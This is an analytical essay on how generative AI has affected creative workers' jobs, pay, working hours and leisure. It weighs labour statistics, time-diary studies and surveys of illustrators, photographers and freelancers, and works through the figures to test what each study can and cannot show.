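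Other figures in the same report don't fit well with the claim that the losses aren't concentrated where AI matters. In the Census Bureau's survey, 46 percent of publishers, 43 percent of film and sound companies and 41 percent of broadcasters used AI, against about 20 percent of all American businesses. In California, film, television and sound lost 29.6 percent of their jobs and traditional media lost 33.8 percent, the steepest falls in the report. So the industries that use AI most also shrank most. This doesn't prove much either, since several studios told the interviewers that they used AI mainly for billing and email, and these industries had other problems.

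The interviews give mixed evidence on job losses. The owner of a visual effects company described a television production where paying fifteen artists to fix the AI's output wiped out the savings. Where corrections cost that much, few people will lose their jobs. Otis College also reports that nobody it interviewed had seen AI replace an entire role. Yet at one video editor's workplace, AI had taken over some tasks and an assistant editor's job was lost as a result. "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore," the editor said. The budget, the editor added, came with talk of the great tools available instead.

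### Artists' pay and hours

Makridis asked a narrower question, whether artists in occupations more exposed to AI fared worse than other artists. To rank the occupations he used an index that estimates what share of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gives some of the scores:

| Occupation | Exposure score |
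|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers and directors | About 0.50 |
| Craft artists and choreographers | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

He then tracked jobs and pay from 2017 to 2024 using employers' reports of staff numbers and wages, and the American Community Survey, a large household survey that includes the self-employed. Pay changed about as much in the more exposed occupations as in the less exposed ones, and the slight advantage for the more exposed was too small to distinguish from zero. The employment results were less clear because the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions of the analysis. Hours changed most. Artists in exposed occupations began working longer in 2022 and were still doing so in 2024.

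Working longer for the same money lowers the hourly rate. An illustrator who earns £26,000 makes £15.29 an hour if she works 1,700 hours and £14.44 if she works 1,800. The longer hours could reflect clients asking for five versions because versions are cheap, or artists spending more time looking for work. AI can hardly have started the trend, however, since the popular image generators arrived only in 2022 and ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that year.

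The study's reassurance about pay is also weaker than it sounds. The less exposed occupations include actors, many of whom were on strike for much of 2023. If the strike cut actors' earnings by 8 percent and AI cut animators' by 5 percent, the comparison would make animators look 3 points better off:

(−5%) − (−8%) = +3 percentage points

The index covers language models, so it may rank painters and illustrators, who compete with image generators, too low. Artists who quit also distort the earnings figures, because average earnings rise when the lowest-paid leave, just as average pay on a freelance website can rise when small jobs disappear.

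Makridis told his university, in the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), that the results were "somewhat positive" but had high standard errors and described the early days of the technology. With high standard errors, he could have missed a moderate fall in pay as easily as a moderate rise.

### Vacancies, layoffs and a forecast

Adobe's 8 percent increase is a rise from roughly 10,500 job adverts in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. The first set came from the websites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, but the second came from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, because Indeed had changed its rules. The difference of 800 adverts could easily come from this change in coverage. September and April are also different seasons for hiring. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, benefits from news that creative work is growing because it sells AI features to the people whose jobs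 it was counting.

Even if the figures are taken at face value, about four-fifths of the growth in vacancies came from adverts that asked for AI skills. Their share rose from 10 to 15 percent, or from about 1,050 adverts to about 1,700, while the number that didn't mention AI rose from about 9,450 to about 9,600. Adobe also estimates that 12 million Americans are training to become creative professionals. If one in a hundred of them applied for one of the 11,300 advertised jobs, there would be more than ten new candidates per job.

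The investment bank Goldman Sachs keeps a running estimate of AI's effect on American employment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that, according to the December edition, AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. The bank also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This total is close to Politano's 200,000 only by coincidence, because it covers the whole economy and Politano included job losses that nobody blamed on AI.

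The count includes only announced layoffs that a company attributed to AI, so it leaves out cases such as a marketing department that doesn't replace two of its eight designers when they retire. Goldman had earlier modelled the total effect at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, roughly twice the monthly average of the layoff count. Goldman's figure covers all the affected industries together, so graphic design's share is unclear.

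Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, recorded 38,579 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers surely didn't fall that much in five months, so companies' explanations for layoffs seem to change faster than the work does.

In 2024 the consultancy CVL Economics forecast that AI would disrupt more than 200,000 American entertainment jobs by 2026, a figure the screenwriter Nick Geisler cites in *The Problem With Letting AI Do the Grunt Work*. If "disrupt" includes changes to how people work, such as an editor now having software sort her footage, the forecast has probably come true. As a forecast of jobs lost to AI, it was almost certainly too high, because film and sound recording lost about 120,000 jobs for all reasons combined, many of them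 before AI could have had any effect, while live entertainment grew.

### Junior workers

Geisler learned to write for a living by writing how-to articles for a website, and ChatGPT can now produce articles like those. He worries most about jobs like that one, which pay beginners while they practise. The evidence on young workers is more consistent than the evidence on creative workers as a whole, but little of it is specifically about creative jobs.

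Another Goldman analysis, covering more than 800 occupations, found that AI's pressure on hiring was strongest at entry level and fairly small across the whole labour market. City AM's *Goldman* reports that advertising was among the industries furthest below their past employment trend. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) describes an August study from Stanford University in which employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19 percent below its expected level. Those occupations include programming, where AI is especially capable, so the figure for young illustrators or copywriters could be quite different.

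*AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) examines whether employment in film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting rose or fell where employers advertised more jobs requiring AI skills, using data from 2018 to 2024. Before late 2022, more such adverts generally went with steady or growing employment. Afterwards, the link stayed positive mainly for men, graduates and people in mid-career, and became weak or negative for the youngest and oldest workers, women and people without a degree.

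Palmedo and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused any of this. Their publishing category also includes software companies, so some of the young workers were junior programmers. Still, the pattern they found would appear if companies wanted editors who can use AI and no longer wanted assistants.

### Freelancers and the missing comparison

Payroll statistics leave out many of the people most likely to have lost work. Politano's data come from employers and Otis College's from unemployment insurance records, so neither includes a self-employed illustrator. If her commissions fall from thirty a year to eighteen, as may have happened to many freelancers on the marketplaces, neither count changes. Makridis prefers the household survey because it includes self-employed workers, but it would still list her as a working artist after that drop, and her loss would appear only in her earnings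 and hours.

To separate AI's effect from those of other causes, researchers would need to compare workers who went through the same strikes, interest rates and streaming cuts but faced different amounts of competition from AI. Storyboard artists and set carpenters come close to this, because they work on the same productions in the same city and both lose work when a series is cancelled. Any fall in storyboard work beyond the fall in carpentry work would be a first estimate of AI's effect.

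If AI is replacing creative workers, storyboard work should have dropped after image generators appeared in 2022, and editing and visual effects work only later, when video tools became good enough to use. Researchers could also compare studios that ban AI with studios that use it. They could follow people through tax records, which include freelance income as well as wages, so that an illustrator who loses her clients and takes an office job would still be in the data.

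The hardest part would be finding out who uses AI. Politano notes that media companies say little about it because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights. Workers hide it too, and a video editor told Otis College that admitting to it might make them seem "expendable". Secret use would make any comparison of users with non-users understate the damage. If AI eliminated 10 percent of jobs at the studios that use it, and half of the studios listed as non-users secretly used it too, the researchers would find a difference of only 5 percentage points.

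## Whether AI gives workers more free time

Makridis found that artists in the occupations most exposed to AI were working longer hours, and there is similar evidence for workers in general. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people to account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks. The sample covers 124,385 people aged 16 to 65, surveyed between 2004 and 2023. The researchers multiplied each person's day by seven to get weekly hours, which averaged 35.2 for work and 55.3 for leisure. Leisure looks high because it includes any time beyond seven hours a day spent sleeping, eating and washing.

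To measure exposure, they had a small OpenAI model compare the most cited AI patents with the tasks of each occupation. They then ranked the occupations from 1 to 100 every year, with information systems managers near the top and dancers and barbers near the bottom. Each step up the ranking went with 0.045 more hours of work a week. For two occupations 50 steps apart, such as one a quarter of the way up and one three-quarters of the way up, the difference is:

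0.045 × 50 = 2.25 hours a week

Some of that gap probably isn't due to AI, since managers already worked longer hours than barbers before chatbots existed. When Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation with itself as its exposure to AI changed, the difference fell to 1.15 hours a week, or about 14 minutes per working day.

They also looked at ChatGPT separately, comparing diaries from 2022 and 2023. Again comparing occupations 50 steps apart in exposure, they found that workers in the more exposed occupations gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure relative to those in the less exposed ones.

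### Which figure measures what

News reports and talks about this research quote several different numbers, partly because the estimates changed between drafts:

| Extra hours a week | Where it appears | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | December 2025 draft | Change within occupations as their exposure grew, 2004 to 2023 |
| 2.2 | February 2025 draft | Gap between more and less exposed occupations, 2004 to 2023 (2.25 in later drafts) |
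| 2.2 | December 2025 draft | Rise since 2020 in jobs that people can do from home, linked to AI monitoring |
| 3.15 | February 2025 draft | Rise from 2022 to 2023, after ChatGPT |
| 3.75 | August and December 2025 drafts | The same rise, re-estimated |
| 3.5 | Emory University news item, October 2025 | Apparently the rise after ChatGPT |

The February draft by Jiang and colleagues describes the 3.15 hours as an increase in "daily" work time. That must be a mistake, because the study uses weekly hours, and an extra 3.15 hours a day would add 22 hours to the week. By August, they had changed both the number and the unit.

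The 3.5-hour figure comes from Emory Business (2025), the magazine of Jiang's business school, which presents it as what happens when someone moves to a job with high exposure. But each respondent was interviewed only once, so the survey data don't track anyone from one job to another. The figure is about 10 percent of the average working week, close to the estimates for ChatGPT and far from the 1.15 hours.

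### Which leisure shrank

Over the whole period, time spent on screens for fun hardly changed with exposure. Nearly all the lost leisure was time away from screens, which fell by 0.9 hours a week. More than half of that fall was in extra sleep, meals and personal care, and another quarter of an hour was in relaxing, travelling and listening to music. Emory Business says that the longer hours displaced socialising and exercise, but the December draft doesn't support this, because the fall in socialising was too small to distinguish from zero and sport belongs to a category that didn't fall.

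That category also includes hobbies and reading, so it is the study's closest measure of private creative time. The estimated change was an increase of about three minutes a week, with an uncertainty of roughly twenty minutes either way, so it could easily be zero. Up to 2023, people in exposed occupations seem to have given up rest rather than hobbies, but AI had not given them noticeably more time for creative hobbies either.

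The survey is also poorly suited to this question. It has separate codes for arts and crafts and for personal writing, but it combines playing music with listening to it. It would probably count a man who spends an evening generating pictures for his daughter's story under leisure computer use, along with people scrolling through videos. And because each person describes only one day, few in any year will have been knitting or writing poems. Researchers could pool the diaries from 2023 onwards and count the entries for arts and crafts and personal writing, which would be a fairer test of the promise than the leisure totals.

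### Why hours might rise

Jiang and colleagues explain the longer hours with a model of an employer who can't see how hard people work and so pays them partly by results. In its simplest form:

effort = worker's share of the result × productivity / cost of effort

If AI lets a designer produce 20 percent more in an hour, each hour earns her more, which gives her a reason to work longer. Consistent with this, hours rose most in occupations where the patents seemed likely to help workers rather than replace them. Hourly pay also rose in those occupations, by about 2.3 percent over 50 steps when each occupation is compared with itself.

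Monitoring can increase effort by raising the worker's share. An employer won't tie pay closely to results that depend on luck, but software that measures work more precisely makes it safer to do so. If the share goes from 50 to 60 percent, effort rises by a fifth. To test this, the researchers looked at jobs that people could do from home when the pandemic began in 2020 and employers rushed to buy monitoring software. Employees in the jobs best suited to such software then worked about 2.2 hours more a week, while self-employed people showed no such rise. This comparison is one of the better parts of the study, although a language model judged which jobs were easy to monitor, and the researchers did not check which employees were actually monitored.

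The simple model leaves out the possibility that people who earn more will want more time off. Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week depended on that. Jiang and colleagues argue that workers haven't taken more time off because they haven't received enough of the gain. The extra hours disappeared in markets where employers had the most vacancies relative to staff, and so had to compete for workers. Where workers had more bargaining power by another measure, about half of the extra hours disappeared. Employees in exposed occupations also rated their jobs lower on the website Glassdoor, but only by 0.026 points on a five-point scale, a difference too small to notice in a single office.

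A self-employed illustrator has no boss to monitor her, but she may well have little bargaining power, because she can refuse to draw extra versions only if other clients are waiting.

### How far to trust the diaries

The diaries end in December 2023, thirteen months after ChatGPT's release, when the software was much weaker than it is now and many firms had barely tried it. The ChatGPT estimate uses data from about 8,100 people over two years. One year of data on each side of the release is too little to tell whether hours in exposed jobs were already growing faster than in others, as they were among Makridis's artists.

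Jiang and colleagues left out the technology sector to study firms that use AI rather than invent it. But the industry codes they removed cover the whole information sector, including publishing, film, sound recording and broadcasting. Their results therefore provide little evidence about many of the people whose jobs Politano counted.

Jiang told Emory Business that she was "cautiously optimistic" and thought the longer hours could be a phase. She compared AI with electric light, which let factory owners keep people at work after dark until the law shortened the working day. If the comparison holds, hours will fall only after someone intervenes to shorten them.

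### What Danish workers did with the time

Diaries can't show whether a particular person used AI, or how much time it saved them. In late 2024, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours.

They estimated the time saved from how often people used a chatbot and how much they thought it saved them on those days. Somebody who uses one weekly and saves between 15 minutes and an hour, counted as 37.5 minutes, saves:

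37.5 / (5 × 480 minutes) ≈ 1.6 percent of working time

AI users saved an average of 3 percent of their working time, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Marketing professionals saved 6.1 percent and journalists 2.5 percent.

Humlum and Vestergaard then asked those who had saved time what they did with it. People could give more than one answer:

| Use of the saved time | All 11 occupations | Marketing | Journalists |
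|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks | 85% | 86% | 85% |
| More of the same task | 29% | 34% | 29% |
| Breaks | 7% | 9% | 5% |
| Leisure | 6% | 8% | 7% |

Very little of the saved hour became free time. Some of it went to new work that AI had created. In workplaces with no AI policy, tools or training, 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, and the share was about twice that where employers promoted chatbots. About a third of the new AI-related tasks consisted of checking AI's output and making sure it met the rules. Chatbots also created more work for 4 percent of workers who had never used one, such as teachers trying to spot homework written by AI.

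The official records show no change in hours or earnings among users compared with similar non-users, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2 percent. That is hard to reconcile with a rise of 3.75 hours, which is more than 10 percent. The comparison would not show the rise if non-users in the same jobs had come under the same pressure to work longer. But the 11 occupations also kept a steady 20 percent share of all hours worked in Denmark, and that share would probably have risen if everyone in them had started working a tenth longer.

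Denmark differs from the United States in ways that might matter. By a rough measure, about 90 percent of Danish workers in these occupations have a collective agreement, which fits the idea that bargaining power decides what happens to hours. Official records could also miss unpaid evening work, which a time diary would include. Neither point settles the disagreement. The Danish data are newer and cover actual users, so they are the better guide to the average user. They suggest that chatbots had not changed the length of the working week by the end of 2024.

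Time savings may have grown since. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, about 55 percent of American workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work. A quarter of recent users said they would have needed less than one extra hour without it, and 31 percent said one or two. According to CBS News, 15 percent said three hours and 15 percent said four.

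People may be counting the time AI saves them but not the extra work it creates, though. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes a survey in which users saved about 11 hours a week but spent more than six checking output, fixing mistakes and rewriting prompts. If the 11 hours don't already allow for this, the real saving is under five hours.

### A company where work expanded

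To study what can happen to the time AI saves, Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing a technology company with 200 employees. She and her colleague Aruna Ranganathan wrote up the results in 2026. The company gave its staff broad access to AI tools but, according to Fortune (2026), didn't force anyone to use them.

Ye told Laura Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that people often expanded their work without being asked. They took on work that others used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening when an idea came to them. They also kept several jobs running at once, with AI working on one while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting for another.

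Ye was most surprised that people enjoyed the work while they were doing it. They talked about momentum and feeling capable of more, but looking back over a longer period, they described being busier and less able to switch off. She worries that managers will get used to the extra output, and that work people took on out of enthusiasm will become their normal workload.

The study covered one company, in an industry keen on AI, and had no similar company without AI for comparison. It can't show how common the pattern is. It does help explain the Danish answers, because people can easily fill an hour saved on a report with a task they couldn't have done before. It also suggests that longer hours aren't always imposed. A designer who learns to animate with AI and stays late to finish a clip has less free time that evening, but may think the time well spent.

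### Evidence of more leisure at home

The strongest evidence for extra leisure comes from households. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tracked web browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They found that adopting ChatGPT greatly increased leisure browsing but did not change time on productive sites, such as those for education and job hunting. They counted time on ChatGPT itself as productive. People mostly opened it during productive tasks, and the researchers conclude that it made those tasks about twice as efficient.

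Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers used only the variation in adoption that they could predict from households' browsing in 2021. Households that had spent more time on sites whose content a chatbot could supply were more likely to adopt ChatGPT. The researchers then treated ChatGPT as the cause of any later difference in leisure between these households and those that had spent less time on such sites.

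Leisure browsing rose by an estimated 150 log points or so, which means it multiplied by about 4.5 (e^1.5). A household that spent two hours a week on leisure browsing and five on productive browsing would now spend nine and five, doubling its total time at the computer from seven hours to fourteen. Since productive browsing didn't shrink, the seven extra hours must have come from something the data don't cover, such as phones, television, housework or sleep. A family that started watching films on a laptop instead of a television would appear to have gained leisure even if its free time hadn't changed.

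The size also depends on a weak lever. A household whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical-sized difference) was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT. An effect of 150 log points on adopters therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 4 percent in leisure browsing between the two kinds of household:

1.5 × 0.025 ≈ 0.04

If anything else made the more exposed households browse 4 percent more for fun by 2024, the estimate could be wrong. Its direction is plausible, since a chatbot's answer often replaces twenty minutes of searching, but the multiple of 4.5 is much harder to believe. The leisure it measures is also browsing, which is closer to scrolling through Sora's feed than to making beautiful things, as Wilde imagined people doing.

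Evidence of shorter working weeks is thinner. Fortune (2026) quotes Eric Yuan, the head of the video-call company Zoom, as saying that "every company will support three days, four days a week", but this is a prediction. Britain's best-known trial of a four-day week ran from June to December 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of the trial, so it can't explain the firms' shorter hours. To show whether AI was responsible for the results, the new trials that OpenAI has proposed would have to compare firms that adopted both AI and shorter hours with firms that adopted only one of them.

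### Who receives the saved time

Suppose an agency pays a designer £30 an hour for a 40-hour week, in which she makes four posters at ten hours each. AI cuts each poster to six hours, so the same four take her 24 hours. The other 16 can go in several directions:

| What the agency does | Hours she works | Posters | Her weekly pay | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes more orders | 40 | 6 or 7 | £1,200 | The agency |
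| Gives clients extra versions for the same fee | 40 | 4 | £1,200 | The clients |
| Shortens her week on full pay | 24 | 4 | £1,200 | The designer |
| Pays her only for the hours she works | 24 | 4 | £720 | The agency, or clients if it cuts prices |

The software is the same in every row. Which row she ends up in depends on how many posters clients want, how hard agencies compete for those clients, and how easily she could find another job.

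The British design and advertising association D&AD (2026) asked 197 creative leaders about AI and found that 70 percent of agencies hadn't changed what they charge, though the work had become faster. It concludes that the gain has passed to clients. That follows if agencies charge by the hour. At £60 an hour, a poster that takes six hours instead of ten costs the client £360 instead of £600. It also follows if clients use the saved hours to ask for more work. But an agency that charges a fixed £600 and finishes four hours sooner keeps the gain itself, so unchanged prices alone don't show who benefited.

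D&AD advises agencies to spend the time saved on deeper thinking and to charge for their decisions and ideas rather than for delivery. That could give a designer more interesting work, which has some value under the test of control, but the designer would still work 40 hours a week. The survey was of leaders, not their staff, and its sponsor, Shutterstock Studios, is part of a company that sells images.

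### Time off and time without work

The designer has 16 free hours in each of the last two rows of the table, but £480 a week less to live on in the last row. The two weeks would look much the same in a time diary. Anyone who reports that AI has given people more leisure therefore needs to check what happened to those people's pay.

One test of whether AI has given people free time or only taken away work is whether they would take their old hours back at the old rate. A designer on a shorter week with full pay would presumably refuse, but an illustrator whose commissions have dropped from thirty a year to eighteen would almost certainly accept. At £300 and ten hours per commission, she has lost £3,600 a year and has 120 more free hours that she didn't ask for.

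A freelancer who loses work to AI may not even be recorded as having more leisure. Jiang and colleagues sensibly count looking for a job as neither work nor leisure, but she may well record an afternoon spent updating her portfolio and writing to cafés as work. Her diary would then show a full week, and a researcher could take this as a sign that AI was keeping her busy.

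## What creative workers report

Freelancers can report losing clients, which time diaries may not show. Trade bodies and universities have surveyed thousands of creative workers about such losses. Many say they have lost work to AI, and some say it has helped them. The proportions vary widely, largely because the surveys had different respondents and measured different things.

### Illustrators

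Britain's Association of Illustrators surveyed 549 illustrators for a report published in autumn 2026. Of these, 46 percent had lost work because a client chose generative AI, compared with 32 percent in 2025. These figures come from *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a summary by the Beijing newspaper 新京报 of a report in the British trade magazine The Bookseller. The 2025 share apparently comes from a survey of 5,000 people. Illustrators who had lost work by the 2025 survey reported losing an average of £9,262 each, according to Doran's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*.

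The 2026 results give a better idea of a typical loss. Among illustrators who could put a figure on it, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in the past 12 months, four in ten at least £5,000 and nearly a quarter at least £10,000. Ten people with these losses would roughly fit that pattern:

£500, £1,000, £1,500, £2,000, £3,000, £4,000, £6,000, £9,000, £15,000, £50,000

Their average loss is £9,200, almost the same as the 2025 figure, but only two of the ten lost that much. An illustrator who lost twelve £300 commissions would be near the middle of this group.

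It is harder to say what the rise from 32 to 46 percent means. Illustrators seem to have answered about any work they had ever lost to AI, so the share would keep rising even if losses came at a steady rate. A change in who replied could also account for it. Suppose that 32 of every 100 illustrators had lost work in both years, but that in 2026 they were 1.8 times as likely to reply as the other 68:

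(32 × 1.8) / (32 × 1.8 + 68) ≈ 46 percent

That is a fairly modest difference in willingness to fill in a form. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, since with 549 replies it would seldom shift it by more than about four points.

The overall share of illustrators who had lost work to AI also depends on how many respondents considered themselves part of a marginalised group. Of those who did, 60 percent had lost work, against 36 percent of the others. The overall share was 46 percent, so about 42 percent of respondents must have been in that group. If only 20 percent had been, the overall share would have been 41 percent.

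More than half of respondents said their income from illustration had fallen in the past year. The association warned against blaming AI for the whole decline, because a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets had also hurt illustrators.

Comic artists also reported losing work, according to *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026), written for a Brazilian comics website. The protection comic artists had on Pixiv in 2022 seems to have weakened.

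### Photographers who lost more and earned more

The Association of Photographers surveyed its members in January 2026. About 20 percent replied, and 58 percent of those said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI, the same share as a year earlier. The average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. Respondents also reported a 10 percent rise in income, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*.

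Part of the explanation is that very few people may have given a sum. PetaPixel puts the total reported loss at about £1.012 million (it prints "£1,012 million", but its conversion to $1.4 million shows what it meant). Dividing the total by the average gives the number of people behind it:

£1,012,000 / £34,900 ≈ 29

With so few people, one or two large losses can change the average a lot. If two of the 29 had lost £300,000 each, the other 27 would have lost about £15,300 on average, hardly more than the year before.

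The 10 percent rise presumably covers everyone who gave an income, most of whom reported no loss. Someone who lost work to AI can also have earned more than last year. For example, a photographer who earned £50,000 last year might have been on course for £65,000 this year until an advertising client generated a £10,000 campaign with AI instead of hiring her. She would earn £55,000, which is 10 percent more than last year but £10,000 less than if the client had hired her.

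The two surveys may also have reached different people. Someone who quit photography in 2025 would probably not have answered in 2026, and average income would rise if the lowest earners were the ones who quit.

The fall in licensing, meaning the sale of permission to use a photograph, also looks larger than it was because fewer people replied the second time. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* gives the totals as about 1.8 million licensed images in one year and 628,000 in the next, a drop of 65 percent. The average per person fell 54 percent, from 10,500 to 4,800. Both sets of figures can be right only if about 171 people answered the first time and 131 the second. The usual figure of 600 replies is 20 percent of the association's 3,000 members, so either most respondents skipped the question or the survey was much smaller than the news reports imply.

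The 54 percent drop is still large, and it is surprising given that incomes rose. PhotoWorkout guesses that the remaining photographers took on more commercial work to make up for it. They may also have sold fewer licences at higher prices, but nobody has published the data needed to check.

Some of the larger estimates are much less reliable. PhotoWorkout's estimate of £104.7 million for the whole membership is £34,900 multiplied by 3,000, and Doran, who runs the association, calculated £43.2 million for 2025 in the same way. Both calculations assume that every member lost the average amount, but 42 percent of respondents had lost nothing, and the members include students, agents and college courses. Doran also wrote that the share losing work was 30 percent in September 2024 and had increased "by 21 per cent" by February 2025. If she meant percentage points, the share in February was 51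 percent, seven points below the 58 percent that the association now gives for 2025.

### What counts as a loss

A much larger survey in Japan found a smaller share of workers reporting losses. The Freelance League of Japan collected 24,991 online replies from manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers in October 2025. Of these, 9.3 percent said they had lost between 10 and 50 percent of their income to generative AI in the past year, and 2.7 percent said they had lost more than half, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Together that is 12 percent, or about 3,000 people.

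Most of the gap between the Japanese 12 percent and the British 46 percent could come from differences in the survey questions. An illustrator on £26,000 a year who loses one £300 commission to AI counts toward the British figure but not the Japanese one, because she has lost only about 1 percent of her income. If she loses twelve such commissions, about 14 percent of her income, she counts toward both.

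The Japanese survey received 25,000 replies, so chance has little effect on its results, but its size doesn't correct for bias if worried people were more likely to reply. Of the respondents, 88.6 percent saw AI as a threat to their livelihood, more than seven times the share that had lost a tenth of their income.

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, checked who their participants were more carefully than most researchers do. (This is a different Jiang from the one who studied time diaries.) Of the 378 participants, 35 came through a professional convention or artists the team trusted. The other 343 came through social media and had to supply evidence, such as a portfolio, that they were professionals. The team recruited all the participants between October 2025 and January 2026, mostly in the United States,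 and did not pay them.

Ninety percent of these artists said that AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, but only 54 percent said that it had reduced their income, and 43 percent saw no change. Artists could check a loss of income against their accounts more easily than a loss of opportunities, which is a judgement about the market. A third of the artists said that their deadlines had become shorter and 65 percent reported no change, which is a smaller effect than the Japanese complaints might suggest.

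The magazine Creative Boom asked about AI more loosely in a survey on fees, which received 380 replies (Cowan, 2026, *Illustrator pricing in 2026*). About 60 percent said that AI had affected their work or income in the past year, and a third of those said "significantly", according to ZURB's *The 21% who feel paid and what they have in common*. The 60 percent could include illustrators who only used a chatbot to write invoices.

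According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39 percent of published British novelists said AI had already reduced their income. This is despite the fact that a reader who wants a particular author's next book can't easily replace it with a generated one. One reason for the lower income was the loss of other work, such as commercial jobs, that some novelists depend on to support their writing.

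| Who answered | Replies | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese freelancers | 24,991 | Lost at least 10% of income to AI in a year | 12% |
| British novelists | Not given | Income already reduced by AI | 39% |
| British illustrators | 549 | Lost work because a client chose AI | 46% |
| Visual artists, mostly American | 378 | AI has reduced income | 54% |
| British photographers | Up to 600 | Lost commissioned work to AI | 58% |
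| Creative Boom's illustrators | 380 | AI affected work or income in a year | About 60% |

### Lower prices without a lost job

AI can also cut a freelancer's income even if she keeps all her clients. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Naim Bin Hasan, a researcher and former freelancer, interviewed 30 Bangladeshis who sell design, programming, marketing and writing on websites such as Upwork and Fiverr. He spoke to each for about an hour, in Bangla, between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups.

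Thirteen of the 21 AI users thought AI was replacing work, compared with three of the nine non-users. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but using AI hadn't convinced most users that it was harmless. Eleven of the 16 who described replacement thought it threatened other people, such as beginners, those who did basic tasks, or those in another trade.

One of Hasan's interviewees said his circle had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people now charged one to three. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then template websites and AI. Another said that clients offered her less and, when she asked why, told her, "I can do this with AI, too."

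A client who says this may not mean it. The café owner could get a usable picture for £10.50, so he can quote that price to an illustrator even if he dislikes generated pictures and intends to hire her. If she gives in and draws the menu for £200, she still gets the job but earns £100 less. The falls in postings on freelance websites don't include losses like hers.

Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which each freelancer takes up AI to stay competitive, but prices fall for all of them because competitors and clients have it too. Suppose a designer sells ten logos a month at $5 each, and each takes her two hours. AI cuts the time to half an hour, but the price drops to $2. She now earns $4 an hour instead of $2.50, but she needs 25 buyers a month to keep earning $50. If she still has only ten, she earns $20 and is short of work.

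Hasan presents the bind as a proposition to test. Only three participants described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Most participants were young students he found through acquaintances and Facebook groups. In Britain, though, 31 percent of the illustrators in the 2026 survey had faced pressure to accept lower fees, and 27 percent had been asked for faster delivery, so the experience isn't confined to logo designers in Bangladesh.

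### From making to checking

Many clients who use AI still hire people, but to do different work. In the British survey, 62 percent of illustrators had received AI images in a client's brief or moodboard (a collage that shows the look a client wants), and clients had asked 36 percent to copy, alter or redraw a generated picture. Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026) reviews a film in which an American artist describes a client who wanted her to recreate a generated image in her own style.

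Clients have always sent reference pictures, but one who sends a finished picture of a fox under an oak has already made most of the decisions that a request for something cheerful and autumnal would have left to the illustrator. A graphic designer Hasan interviewed had to redo such ideas "in our own way", which suggests that she didn't find them very helpful.

Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that freelancers lose both pay and skill as their work shifts from producing to correcting. Clients generate routine work themselves, notice that it reads as machine-written, and hire someone to correct it for less than they used to pay for an original. A copywriter who spends the week removing errors from generated drafts is no longer practising writing. Employees may get training from their firms, but freelancers mostly learn through paid jobs.

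Translators went through this earlier. When machine translation became good enough, agencies began paying them to correct its drafts, known as post-editing, at a lower rate than for translating from scratch. Yet correcting a fluent draft with hidden mistakes can take more care than translating the text afresh. Illustrators can face the same problem. If an illustrator charges £300 for ten hours' drawing and a client offers £180 to redraw a generated image, she keeps her hourly rate of £30 only if the job takes six hours or less. If it takes eight, she earns £22.50 an hour.

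Rajpal expects the situation to get worse as AI makes fewer mistakes. Clients will then need fewer corrections to its work, and people who spent years making them will have neither kept their old craft nor learned a new one. The prediction comes from a short position paper that draws on interviews Rajpal has not yet published and doesn't measure anyone's skill or pay over time.

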